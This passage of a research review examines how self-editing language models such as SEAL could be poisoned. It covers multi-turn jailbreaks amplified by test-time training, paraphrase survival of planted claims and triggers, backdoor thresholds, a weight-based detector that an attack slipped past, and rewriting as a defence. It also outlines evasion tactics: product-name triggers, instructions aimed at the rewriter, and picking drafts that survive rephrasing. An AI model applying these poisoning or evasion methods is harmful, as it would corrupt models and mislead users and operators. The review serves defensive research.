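Training several times on a few tokens can also break a model. Some of the models in these experiments kept repeating the agreeable opening, echoed the request or produced gibberish. A language model acting as judge can misclassify such output as a harmful answer because the output starts by agreeing.

To see how often this happens, Antonelli and colleagues added 50 broken outputs to a benchmark of 300 human-labelled answers. The judge marked all 50 as unsafe, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 78%. Adding a check in which a model first decides whether the text is a real answer raised accuracy to 92.3%. The attack figures above count only answers that passed this check, so broken outputs probably don't explain them. An experiment with hostile documents on SEAL would need a similar check, since SEAL trains ten times on each short line of a self-edit.

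### Updates that last for a conversation

In SEAL, text the model reads today can change an answer it gives much later. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this with a simulated chat service. After answering each user message, the service takes one training step on that message and stores the change in a LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights), which it keeps until the conversation ends. The attacker only needs to send messages.

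The service never trains on its own replies, so it may seem odd that the updates should affect them. Its training rule comes from Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, who wanted to adapt models to specialist subjects without having any correct answers to train on. The rule lowers the perplexity of the user's message, a measure of how badly the model predicts it:

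$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the message. A small training step of size $\eta$ that makes the question $x$ more likely changes the log-probability of an answer $y$ by about

$$\eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x),\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big\rangle$$

If the gradients for a question and its answer point in broadly the same direction, learning the question also makes the answer more likely. Hu and colleagues computed the dot product of the two gradients on 400 batches of specialist questions and answers, and it was zero or positive in 98.75% of them. They use LoRA because it causes less forgetting than updating all the weights.

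The formula doesn't distinguish helpful answers from harmful ones. But a refusal is also an answer to a harmful question, and the formula doesn't explain why compliance should gain more than refusal, so that explanation has to come from experiments.

Feng and colleagues prepared 100 conversations, each with a different harmful goal. Each has 12 user messages that start harmless and move towards the goal in small steps. The service trains on the first 11 and then answers the last one, which makes the harmful request. Such a conversation can weaken a model's refusals even when its weights are fixed, so the researchers sent the same messages to a copy with updates switched off. The difference between the two copies shows the effect of the updates, including any effect of the different replies the copies give along the way.

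A language model scored the final answers, and on a sample of 200 answers it agreed with human labels 96% of the time. The table gives the share of goals for which the attack succeeded, first with a single answer and then with at least one success in ten:

| Model | One answer, no updates | One answer, updates | Ten answers, no updates | Ten answers, updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
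| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, the updates added 13 percentage points with one answer and 22.25 points with ten. The two models that had resisted best without updates lost the most in relative terms. Shuffling the first 11 messages weakened the attack overall, but the updates still added 16 to 26 points with ten answers, so the training effect doesn't depend on the careful escalation.

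In a further test on Qwen3-8B, Feng and colleagues deleted the conversation and sent only the final request. This test is the most relevant to SEAL, because the hostile document isn't in the model's context when later users query it. The attack succeeded for 5% of goals in ten tries with the original weights and 35% with the updated weights, so some of its effect persisted through the weight changes alone.

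This change was narrow. Weights from one conversation gave a 2.1% success rate with single answers on the other 99 goals, against 1% for the original weights. Antonelli and colleagues found much broader damage when they trained on examples from one category of harm, such as cybercrime. The model then complied with harmful requests in almost every other category, probably because the examples include agreement and so teach a general habit of agreeing. After five steps on the examples, their Qwen3 8B also refused only 0.1% of harmless requests, down from 12.8%.

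### Replacing the training text

In the experiment that bears most directly on rewriting, Feng and colleagues separated what the model reads from what it trains on. The model still received and answered the attack messages, but after each reply the service trained on a substitute text. The substitute was a benign message on the same topic, a harmful message from an attack with a different goal, or a benign instruction on an unrelated subject. The success rates with ten answers were:

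| Model | No updates | Trained on attack messages | Same topic, benign | Different topic, harmful | Different topic, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 85% | 64% | 72% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69% | 85% | 66% | 74% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 51% | 30% | 26% | 21% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 19% | 43% | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| Average | 43.8% | 66.0% | 43.5% | 48.3% | 43.5% |

Training on benign text about the same topic adds no risk on average. Llama remains 10 points above its result without updates, which could be remaining risk or chance. Each figure rests on 100 goals, and unrelated benign text moved Gemma up by 9 points and Qwen2.5 down by 11. Harmful text on a different topic added only 4.5 points on average, so the attack needs training text that is both harmful and close to the final request.

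The benign text that Feng and colleagues supplied was on the same topic as the messages it replaced and about the same length. It represents what a perfect filtering rewriter would produce. If a self-editing model could filter this well, its updates would probably add little to this kind of attack.

However, the experiment doesn't test whether a model would filter this well. A separate model wrote the substitutes from a benign counterpart of each harmful goal, rather than by rewriting the attack messages. SEAL's writer has the hostile document in its prompt, so the document's claims and tone can carry over into what it writes. A useful rewriter also has to keep whatever is true in the document, which the experiment didn't require.

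The substitutes also kept the attacker's words out of training completely, whereas SEAL apparently trains on the original passage as well. Training on the original passage seems to do little by itself to teach false facts, but it may do more to weaken refusals, because a single training step on each of 11 unaltered messages was enough to weaken them here. Operators therefore have a stronger reason to leave the passage out if they want to protect refusals than if they worry only about false facts.

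The largest difference is that the chat service never trains on the model's replies, whereas SEAL trains on its self-edits. Without any updates, the models gave a harmful answer to the final request in about a third of the conversations, but neither study tested how much of an attack reaches the weights through the model's own output.

Training on text that doesn't look harmful can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) weakened refusals in three models using training data in which a safety classifier flagged nothing.

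Even so, hiding the harm seems to make the text less useful to an attacker. Feng and colleagues tried two other kinds of multi-message attack that avoid explicit harmful requests until the end. For one, the updates changed success with ten answers by between −16 and +4 points. For the other, no result moved by more than 2.5 points. In these tests, innocent-looking text taught the model little that helped the attacker, and the text that did help was openly harmful. To launder that text, a rewriter would have to remove the visible harm but keep the effect.

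### Screening the text and checking the weights

A service can inspect the text before training on it. Feng and colleagues ran each of the first 11 messages through Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and ended the conversation at the first unsafe message. This stopped all 100 attacks before the final request. The first unsafe message was detected at message 6.56 on average, so the service would usually have trained on several attack messages by then. An operator would therefore want to discard the adapter as well as end the conversation. Feng and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, so it is unknown how often this screen would end ordinary users' conversations.

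Screening worked well here partly because the attack messages become openly harmful. The categories in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) include violence, illegal acts, self-harm, sexual content and personal data. False information counts mainly when it concerns government actions, historical events or public figures. Neither the false claim that the Tarn kettle halves electricity use nor a slanted preference for the Tarn fits these categories. Screening the self-edit as well as the document wouldn't catch either, because both texts would look harmless.

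A service can also check what an update did to the weights. Antonelli and colleagues keep a private set of 100 harmful requests, each with the opening of a compliant answer. For each pair, they measure how far the update lowered the perplexity of that opening, $D_i$. The detector then divides the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops:

$$d = \frac{\overline{D}}{s_D}$$

A high value means that harmful answers became more likely fairly consistently across the set. In the held-out test on four models, the detector caught every attack with supplied examples and raised false alarms on at most 2% of benign updates. Antonelli and colleagues warn that an attacker who guessed the private set could probably evade the detector.

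The attack on the chat service evaded the detector, even though it wasn't designed to. Feng and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B's weights before the conversation and after the eleventh message, using the published threshold for that model. The detector flagged none of the 100 attacks, 73 of which had succeeded. Recalibrating the threshold didn't help. They also scored each update separately and used the highest score in each conversation, but at the published threshold this flagged 80% of the attacks and 81% of 400 ordinary conversations.

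The detector probably failed because each attack mainly affected its own request, which barely shows in a score that rises with consistent change across 100 different requests. A false claim about one kettle would be even harder to catch this way, because the operator would have to know in advance to include reference questions about kettles.

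## Which kinds of poisoned text survive rephrasing

Feng and colleagues found that weight updates add little risk when the training text is benign, but they had a separate model write that text from scratch. A self-editing model has to write its training text from the hostile document. The closest measurement of this case comes from Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They mainly studied whether text planted in public web comments can reach pretraining data, but they also tested rephrasing, because some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them.

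### From a web comment to training data

Someone who posts a comment under an article can't know whether a developer will train on that page. For the comment to reach the training data, the page has to accept comments, the text-extraction software has to keep the comment, and the page has to pass the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the probability of each step separately.

They found comment systems on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in open pretraining datasets. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in stored copies of such pages, so that no live website was affected. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Finally, 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Together:

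$$P(\text{included}) = 0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

Even a small share of the training data can still matter, since Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Most of the loss comes from pages with no comment section, which an attacker can skip. About 4% of posted comments would reach the training data. However, only about 23% of the pages with comment systems accepted comments without an account.

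The filters check a text's style but not whether it is true. One test comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia easily passed the quality filter. Propagandists already publish on this scale. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl contains material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites.

Most of this chain doesn't apply to a self-editing model, which reads whatever page someone gives it. The rewriting step does apply.

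### What the paraphrase kept

Graf and colleagues tested four attacks from Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*. The first three use a trigger, in this case the meaningless string "cfnm":

- **Denial of service:** a question with the trigger, followed by 256 random characters, to make the model produce gibberish
- **Instruction extraction:** a question with the trigger, followed by the same question word for word, to make the model repeat its instructions
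- **Jailbreaking:** a harmful question with the trigger, followed by a harmful answer
- **Belief manipulation:** a question comparing two similar things, followed by an answer that favours one of them

For each attack, they planted the text in more than 250 pages that had already passed the filters. They split each page into paragraphs of at most 225 words and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each one separately. The prompt asked for "high-quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia". They then checked what was left:

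| What they looked for | Pages | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer (jailbreaking) | 300 | 70.0% |
| Claim that one thing is better (belief manipulation) | 300 | 65.3% |
| The same claim, still in question-answer format | 300 | 34.3% |
| Trigger (jailbreaking) | 300 | 6.7% |
| Trigger with random characters (denial of service) | 257 | 1.2% |
| Trigger with verbatim repetition (instruction extraction) | 310 | 1.0% |

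A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning of a text and change its wording. The claim that Citroën makes better cars than Renault for rough roads is part of the meaning, so a rewriter should keep it, and the prompt doesn't tell the model to check whether it is true. The string "cfnm" means nothing and looks like a typing error. Random characters and repeated questions don't belong in an encyclopedia either, so a model imitating Wikipedia is likely to remove them. Rephrasing therefore filters out text that looks odd, but not false claims written in ordinary prose.

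The two lowest figures are partly a result of how the researchers measured survival. Both tests counted an attack as surviving only if its trigger survived, and the test for repetition also required at least 20 characters to reappear exactly. The results show that the complete attacks rarely survived, but they don't show how often GPT-4o-mini would remove gibberish or repetition that had no trigger attached.

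In the jailbreaking results, rephrasing often removed the trigger but kept the harmful answer. The answer survived in 70.0% of the pages and the trigger in only 6.7%, so at least 63.3% kept the answer without the trigger. In those pages, an exchange planted to teach a hidden behaviour had become ordinary harmful text. A model trained on it might become more willing to help anyone with harmful requests, not just people who know the trigger. But the attack would also be harder to hide, because ordinary tests could reveal the change and a safety classifier could flag the text.

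### How far the survival rates apply to SEAL

The rewriting prompt in this experiment resembles SEAL's "rewrite" prompt more than its "implications" prompt, so the survival rates are a better guide to the "rewrite" prompt. The writers also differ, because SEAL's main experiment used a base model and GPT-4o-mini is not one.

The planted text was a short comment, about 38 words on average, on a page about something else. Graf and colleagues don't explain why about a third of the claims disappeared, but GPT-4o-mini may have dropped some because they were irrelevant to the surrounding paragraph. In a document about the Tarn kettle, the claim that it halves electricity use would be the main point. Claims in a document written entirely by the attacker would therefore probably survive more often than the 65.3% measured for these comments.

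A rewriter can also make a claim stronger. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) found that a language model rephrasing 501 medical texts sometimes turned cautious statements into confident ones. If the same happened with the kettle, "some owners report lower bills" could become "the Tarn lowers bills".

SEAL apparently also trains on the original passage, which still contains the trigger, so the trigger's low survival rate is less reassuring.

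An attacker could also choose a trigger that a paraphrase has to keep, such as a product name. If the attacker wants the model to behave differently only when someone mentions a product called the Tarn, any usable summary of the passage will contain the word "Tarn". Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a trigger of this kind, a file path containing the word "anthropic". They wanted to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's script whenever such a path came up.

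The poison took two forms. Demonstrations were imitation transcripts in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the malicious command. Declarations were ordinary documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated as fact the rule linking the trigger to the command. After pretraining on declarations and then clean training as an agent, the largest model, with four billion weights, ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 3.2% after the same training with demonstrations.

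A backdoor written as a declaration is a claim, and claims survived paraphrasing best. Hu, Hu and colleagues didn't rephrase their poisoned text, so we don't know whether the exact command would survive. Still, the 6.7% figure probably applies more to nonsense strings than to triggers in general.

These results cover rewriting for quality, so they may not apply to rewriting meant as a defence, as in *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026). The four attacks also leave out poison that contains no visible claim.

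### Five self-edits instead of one

When SEAL learns 200 passages together, it trains on five self-edits for each passage. A claim then has five chances to get into the training data. If each self-edit keeps the claim with probability 0.653, independently of the others, the chance that at least one keeps it is

$$1-(1-0.653)^5 \approx 99.5\%$$

For a trigger that survives with probability 0.067, it is

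$$1-(1-0.067)^5 \approx 29.3\%$$

On this calculation, sampling several self-edits makes rewriting almost useless as a filter for claims and noticeably weaker as a filter for triggers.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, because 65.3% is an average over pages. Some claims may be so central that nearly every paraphrase keeps them, and others so marginal that nearly every paraphrase drops them. Let $\theta$ be the survival rate for one particular document, and $\bar\theta$ the average over documents. The chance of at least one survival in five, averaged over documents, is

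$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta)^5\big] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar\theta)^5$$

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this inequality for repeated attempts at a problem, and the same mathematics applies here. The simple calculation gives an upper limit, and the true figure is lower whenever documents differ.

How much lower depends on how widely they differ. Bay and Yearick measure this with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if every document has the same survival rate and 1 if each document's claim either always survives or never does. For language models solving maths problems, they found values of about 0.4 to 0.6. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for paraphrased poison, but if survival rates follow a beta distribution, a standard model for varying probabilities, their formula gives:

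| Differences between documents | Claim survives at least once | Trigger survives at least once |
|---|---|---|
| None ($\rho = 0$) | 99.5% | 29.3% |
| Similar to the maths problems ($\rho = 0.5$) | 86.7% | 14.5% |
| Every document all or nothing ($\rho = 1$) | 65.3% | 6.7% |

There is some reason to expect large differences in how often claims survive rephrasing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that a model's repeated answers to the same prompt are very similar even with settings meant to encourage variety. If five paraphrases of a document are nearly the same, they will tend to keep or drop the same claims. However, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) weakens this evidence by attributing much of the measured similarity to the answers sharing a prompt.

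The "rewrite" prompt adds another kind of dependence, because the model writes several versions in one self-edit and can see the earlier ones as it writes. If the first version omits something, the later ones could omit it too.

The average number of surviving copies doesn't depend on $\rho$. With five self-edits, it is 3.3 for a claim and 0.3 for a trigger. But $\rho$ does affect how the copies are spread across documents. With $\rho = 0$, almost every hostile document has a few copies of its claim in the training data. With $\rho = 1$, about two-thirds of the documents have all five copies there and the rest have none.

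An attacker with their own copy of SEAL could test many drafts of a hostile document and use the one whose claim survives rephrasing most often. The more the drafts' survival rates vary, the more the attacker gains by choosing among them, so a low average survival rate would be poor protection against such an attacker.

### Whether the planted preference lasts

Graf and colleagues ran a separate training experiment to test how planted text affects a model. They wrote 60 short texts for each of three preferences: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, and Pfizer over Moderna. From each set, they used 40 texts as poison and held back 20 for testing. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights from scratch on web text containing small amounts of this poison. They then gave the models clean instruction tuning, the supervised fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant.

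The score is how often a model gives a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A clean model scores a little over 50%. With poison as 0.1% of the pretraining text, the increases over a clean model of the same size were:

| Model size | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
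| 65M | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150M | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260M | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709M | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3B | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Before instruction tuning, the bias was about the same at every size. Afterwards, much less of it remained in the larger models. With only three comparisons and 20 test texts for each, the last two figures are too close to zero to tell apart.

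The researchers in this experiment mixed their handwritten poison into the pretraining data without rephrasing it, so nobody has measured how strongly a paraphrased claim biases a model. Multiplying the 65.3% survival rate by these increases would not give a reliable estimate, because paraphrasing also changes a text's format. About half of the claims that survived rephrasing had lost their question-answer format. The closest match to those claims in the training experiment is a version without speaker labels, and in the 1.3B model none of its effect remained after instruction tuning.

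The backdoor in the experiments by Hu, Hu and colleagues survived instruction tuning and two further stages of training, and it was stronger in larger models. With declarations and the file-path trigger, its success rate rose from 13.1% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain the contrast. Counting an attack as successful if it works once in 32 tries is a generous standard. Clean training may also contain nothing that would correct a rule about unusual file paths, whereas it could easily disturb a mild preference between two companies. Variety may matter too, since the 1.3B model saw the same 40 texts tens of thousands of times each, while the backdoor experiment used poison on thousands of topics in dozens of styles. If variety makes poison last, a self-editing model could help an attacker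 by rewording the document.

In the experiment with planted preferences, clean instruction tuning came after the poison and removed most of its effect. SEAL reverses that order, since a self-editing model may have finished instruction tuning long before it reads the hostile document, and only further self-edits follow. The effects measured before instruction tuning may therefore better indicate the risk right after an update.

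### What a count of 250 documents means for a single document

Graf and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and a million web pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set. The target of 250 comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

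The 250 poisoned documents were only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training text. Their number mattered far more than their share, so adding clean text did not dilute the attack.

The 250-document threshold applies to nearly the same gibberish attack that paraphrasing almost always destroyed. If a developer trained only on rephrased pages and 1.2% of the poisoned documents survived, an attacker would need about 21,000 documents for 250 to get through. Combining the threshold for gibberish with the survival rate for false claims would make poisoning through a rewriter look much easier than the evidence supports.

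The threshold also varies with the attack. *SilentCall* (2026) planted hidden tool calls in a four-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning. The paper also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, but no attack worked with fewer than 750. In a single training run by Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2,500 documents with a rare trigger produced the malicious command on only 1.4% of prompts.

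For a false claim, 250 has no bearing on SEAL, which can already learn facts from a single document.

For a backdoor, the number of training steps on poisoned text may be a better measure to compare than the number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text, because packing more poison into each update made the poison less efficient. SEAL trains on each line of a self-edit ten times, so one document whose self-edit has five lines containing the planted behaviour would produce 50 poisoned updates.

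In fine-tuning experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo, also one example at a time, a backdoor that switched the model's answers to German took hold with 50 to 90 poisoned examples. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold from its lowest setting cut the number needed from 90 to 20. So 50 updates may be enough, especially since SEAL's learning rate is fairly high. The comparison is loose because those examples were all different and the model saw each one once, whereas SEAL repeats the same few lines.

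A backdoor with a nonsense trigger is harder to plant. If the writer drops the trigger, it remains only in the original passage, so the model gets ten updates on identical text, fewer than even the 20 examples that sufficed at the highest learning rate. An attacker with one document would do better to use a trigger that the writer has a reason to repeat, such as the kettle's name.

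## Rewriting training data as a defence

In Graf and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini removed most nonsense triggers even though it was instructed only to improve the English. A rewriter instructed to remove attacks might do much more. Halloran and Bhatt tested this in May 2026 in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, and their results are the best evidence so far that rewriting can work as a filter.

### Four ways to rewrite a dataset

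The defence acts before training. A separate model rewrites every example in a dataset that may contain poison, and the model under attack then trains only on the rewritten versions. Halloran and Bhatt compared four ways of doing this:

- plain paraphrase, with the prompt "Paraphrase the following text:" and nothing else
- security instructions, which ask for text that protects private information, prevents misuse and stays relevant to the task
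- a general safety prompt, which states that an attacker has altered the text and asks for a short, safe rephrasing without false information, manipulation or propaganda
- the same safety prompt with three benign examples, chosen separately for each text

Plain paraphrase and the security instructions come from earlier work on protecting models from hostile prompts. The version with examples is new, and Halloran and Bhatt call it open-book benign rewriting. It needs a collection of texts that the operator believes to be harmless. For each training example $x$, it works as follows:

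1. An embedding model $\phi$ turns $x$ into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. A search finds the three texts $b$ in the benign collection that are most similar to $x$, using the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\text{similarity}(x,b)=\frac{\phi(x)^\top \phi(b)}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(b)\|}$$

3. The rewriter receives the safety prompt $s$, the three texts and the training example, in the order $[s;\,b_1;\,b_2;\,b_3;\,x]$.
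4. It writes a new version $\hat{x}$ of at most 256 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token.
5. The new version replaces $x$ in the training data.

The examples show the rewriter what harmless text on a similar subject looks like. For a request about breaking into a government database, the search might find ordinary questions about managing databases.

The benign texts came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of instructions and answers. The rewriter was always NeuralDaredevil-8B-abliterated, a model with eight billion weights. "Abliterated" means that someone has edited the weights to suppress refusals, which was presumably useful because an ordinary assistant might refuse to rewrite harmful text.

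### Results against backdoors

The attacks came from *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for backdoors and defences. Each poisoned dataset had 800 examples. In half of them, a harmful request contained a trigger and was followed by a harmful answer, and in the other half, a harmful request had no trigger and was followed by a refusal. A model trained on both halves learns to refuse harmful requests unless they contain the trigger.

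The five attacks share three trigger phrases, so they are less varied than they might seem. One puts "BadMagic" at a random place in the request, another begins the request with "Discussing OpenAI", and a third begins it with "Current year: 2024". The fourth picks one of the three phrases at random, and the fifth uses all of them together.

Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion weights. They counted an attack as successful whenever the model did not refuse a harmful request that contained the trigger. The table gives averages over the attacks and models:

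| Defence | When it acts | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | Before training | 41.0% |
| Security instructions | Before training | 42.9% |
| General safety prompt | Before training | 40.2% |
| Safety prompt with benign examples | Before training | 30.7% |
| CROW | During training | 68.6% |
| CleanGen | While answering | 49.0% |
| Search for a safer sampling temperature | While answering | 67.1% |
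| Rounding the weights (quantisation) | After training | 71.5% |

CROW changes the training so that small disturbances inside the model have less effect on its later layers. CleanGen looks for suspicious tokens as the model writes and replaces them. CleanGen was slightly better than rewriting with benign examples on Qwen2.5-7B (14.7% against 16.5%), but much worse on the other three models.

Most of the protection came from rewording alone, as one would expect from the survival rates for triggers. Plain paraphrase accounts for 33.6 of the 43.9 points that the best method gained.

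To have this effect, the rewriting must have disrupted most of the poisoned examples. When Li and colleagues cut the number of poisoned examples from 400 to 100, the success rate of the "BadMagic" attack only fell from 87.9% to 82.7%, so a filter that removed three-quarters of them and left the rest intact would have achieved very little.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other defences because it covers only backdoors that unlock harmful answers. Li and colleagues also tested backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests. CleanGen reduced the success rate of those backdoors from 84.1% to 0.09%, and CROW reduced it to 4.7%. Li and colleagues attribute this to refusal backdoors always producing much the same sentence, which is easier to suppress than a wide range of harmful answers.

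### Poison without a trigger

A false claim or a slanted preference doesn't need a trigger, so the backdoor results say little about the attacks that seem most likely to work on a self-editing model. Halloran and Bhatt ran a second experiment that is closer to this case. They mixed 100 openly harmful examples into 4,900 harmless ones and fine-tuned the same four models. They then measured how the models responded to 323 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test:

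| Model | Before poisoning | No defence | Plain paraphrase | Security instructions | Safety prompt | With benign examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.7% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 35.1% | 54.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.2% | 70.9% | 58.0% | 43.5% | 64.4% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.3% | 76.2% | 58.8% | 41.2% | 71.5% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 72.0% | 73.3% | 57.8% | 49.2% | 33.4% |
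| Average | 13.1% | 69.1% | 61.9% | 44.4% | 59.8% | 31.1% |

Plain paraphrase, which had nearly halved the success of the backdoors, protected neither Llama model and gave the Qwen models only modest protection. This data has no trigger for paraphrasing to remove, so a faithful paraphrase keeps the harmful content. The safety prompt was hardly better on average, which is surprising because it explicitly asks the rewriter to remove malicious intent.

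Adding the benign examples to that prompt cut the average from 59.8% to 31.1%. The two methods differ only in the examples, so this is good evidence that the examples caused the drop, but it is less clear how. They may help the rewriter recognise harm, or the rewriter may copy so much from them that little of the original text remains. Halloran and Bhatt did not measure how much of each text the rewriter kept.

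These figures are also somewhat noisy. The rewriter always chooses the most probable token, so each method should produce the same rewritten dataset for all four models, but the results with the security instructions ranged from 35.1% to 57.8%. Small differences between methods on one model therefore probably don't mean much.

### The cost in time and ability

Rewriting added little time. In a timing test with Llama-3.1-8B, rewriting 800 examples with the benign texts took 68 seconds, and the whole run, including training and testing, went from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. With CleanGen the run took 33.7 minutes, nearly all of it spent generating answers, so the slowdown would continue for as long as the model was in use.

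To check whether rewriting damages ordinary abilities, Halloran and Bhatt rewrote LIMA, a harmless instruction dataset, and fine-tuned the models on the result. They then tested the models on seven benchmarks of general knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. Compared with training on the original LIMA, training on the version rewritten with benign examples left one model's average score unchanged and raised the others' by up to 1.5 points.

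This is reassuring for teaching a model to follow instructions, but not for teaching it the contents of a document. None of the seven benchmarks tests knowledge of LIMA's contents, so a rewriter could delete half the facts in the dataset without lowering these scores.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Halloran and Bhatt also present two theorems as a guarantee that benign examples make rewriting safer. The theorems treat the rewriter as being in one of two hidden states, benign ($\zeta=B$) or malicious ($\zeta=M$). Let $c^+$ be the rewriter's prompt with the examples and $c^-$ the same prompt without them. According to Theorem 1, the examples make the benign state more probable:

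$$p(\zeta=B\mid c^+) > p(\zeta=B\mid c^-)$$

According to Theorem 2, the rewritten text is therefore more likely to be benign.

The proofs, in the appendix, depend on strong assumptions. One is that, for a given text to rewrite, the prompt affects the rewriter's output only by changing the probabilities of the two states. This rules out the rewriter borrowing wording from the examples, although Halloran and Bhatt suggest elsewhere that the examples help partly by providing safe phrasing.

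Another assumption is that benign examples are more probable in the benign state than in the malicious one:

$$p(b_{1:3}\mid\zeta=B) > p(b_{1:3}\mid\zeta=M)$$

Bayes' theorem then multiplies the odds of the benign state by a number greater than one, which gives Theorem 1, so the assumption already contains nearly all of the theorem. Halloran and Bhatt justify the assumption by pointing out that the examples come from a benign collection. But the search picks them for their similarity to $x$ and would find something benign for any text, hostile or not, so they carry no information about whether $x$ is malicious. The assumption has to be about how benign examples affect a particular rewriter, which only an experiment can establish.

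Theorem 2 rests on this equation, in which $q_B$ and $q_M$ are the probabilities of a benign output in the two states:

$$\Pr(\hat{x}^+ \text{ benign})-\Pr(\hat{x}^- \text{ benign}) = (q_B-q_M)\,\big[p(\zeta=B\mid c^+)-p(\zeta=B\mid c^-)\big]$$

Suppose the rewriter produces benign text with probability $q_B = 0.9$ in the benign state and $q_M = 0.5$ in the malicious state. If the examples raise the probability of the benign state from 60% to 80%, the probability of benign text rises by $0.4\times0.2$, or 8 percentage points. However, the proof assumes only that $q_B$ is at least as large as $q_M$. If they are equal, the increase is zero, so the theorem's strict inequality doesn't follow.

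That gap matters for false claims. The sentence about the Tarn kettle halving electricity use doesn't look malicious, so a rewriter might keep it equally often in either state, and the benign examples would then make no difference. Even where the theorems hold, they don't give the size of the gain. They also cover only the rewritten text, not the behaviour of a model that trains on it, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

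### The attacks that still succeeded

With the best method, the models still failed to refuse 30.7% of harmful requests that contained a trigger. Some of these failures may be unrelated to the backdoor. Halloran and Bhatt don't report how often the same models failed before poisoning, but Li and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B, failed to refuse 31.7% of triggered requests without any attack. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Halloran and Bhatt tested, failed to refuse 44.6% after poisoning and rewriting, so the defence may have reversed most of the poisoning's effect.

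The measure can also overstate the attack's success, because it counts any reply that isn't a refusal, even harmless advice in response to a harmful request. The unpoisoned Llama-3.1-8B scored only 2.1% on StrongREJECT, which rates the content of the answer.

Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken refusals too. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-2-7b-chat on school maths problems, and its share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 99.8% to 82.1%. Rewriting could have made this worse in the backdoor experiment, where half the dataset showed the model refusing harmful requests. A rewriter that turned those requests into harmless ones would have removed the examples that teach refusal.

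The experiment without triggers does include figures from before the poisoning. Without a defence, the poison raised the average success rate by 56 points, and about 18 of those remained after rewriting with benign examples. The remaining increase varied widely between models, at 3.5 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 31.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper has no control model fine-tuned on a rewritten dataset that never contained poison, so it is unclear how much of the remaining increase comes from surviving poison and how much from fine-tuning.

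Halloran and Bhatt used existing attacks with fixed triggers and did not adapt them to get past a rewriter. An attacker who expected rewriting could use a product name as the trigger, or address instructions to the rewriter, which reads the poisoned text in the same prompt as its safety rules. If the operator collected the benign examples from the web, the attacker could try to plant text there as well. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a poisoned dataset that survives paraphrasing. The 30.7% therefore applies to attackers who did not prepare for the defence, and those who did might achieve more.

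### A separate rewriter and a self-editing writer

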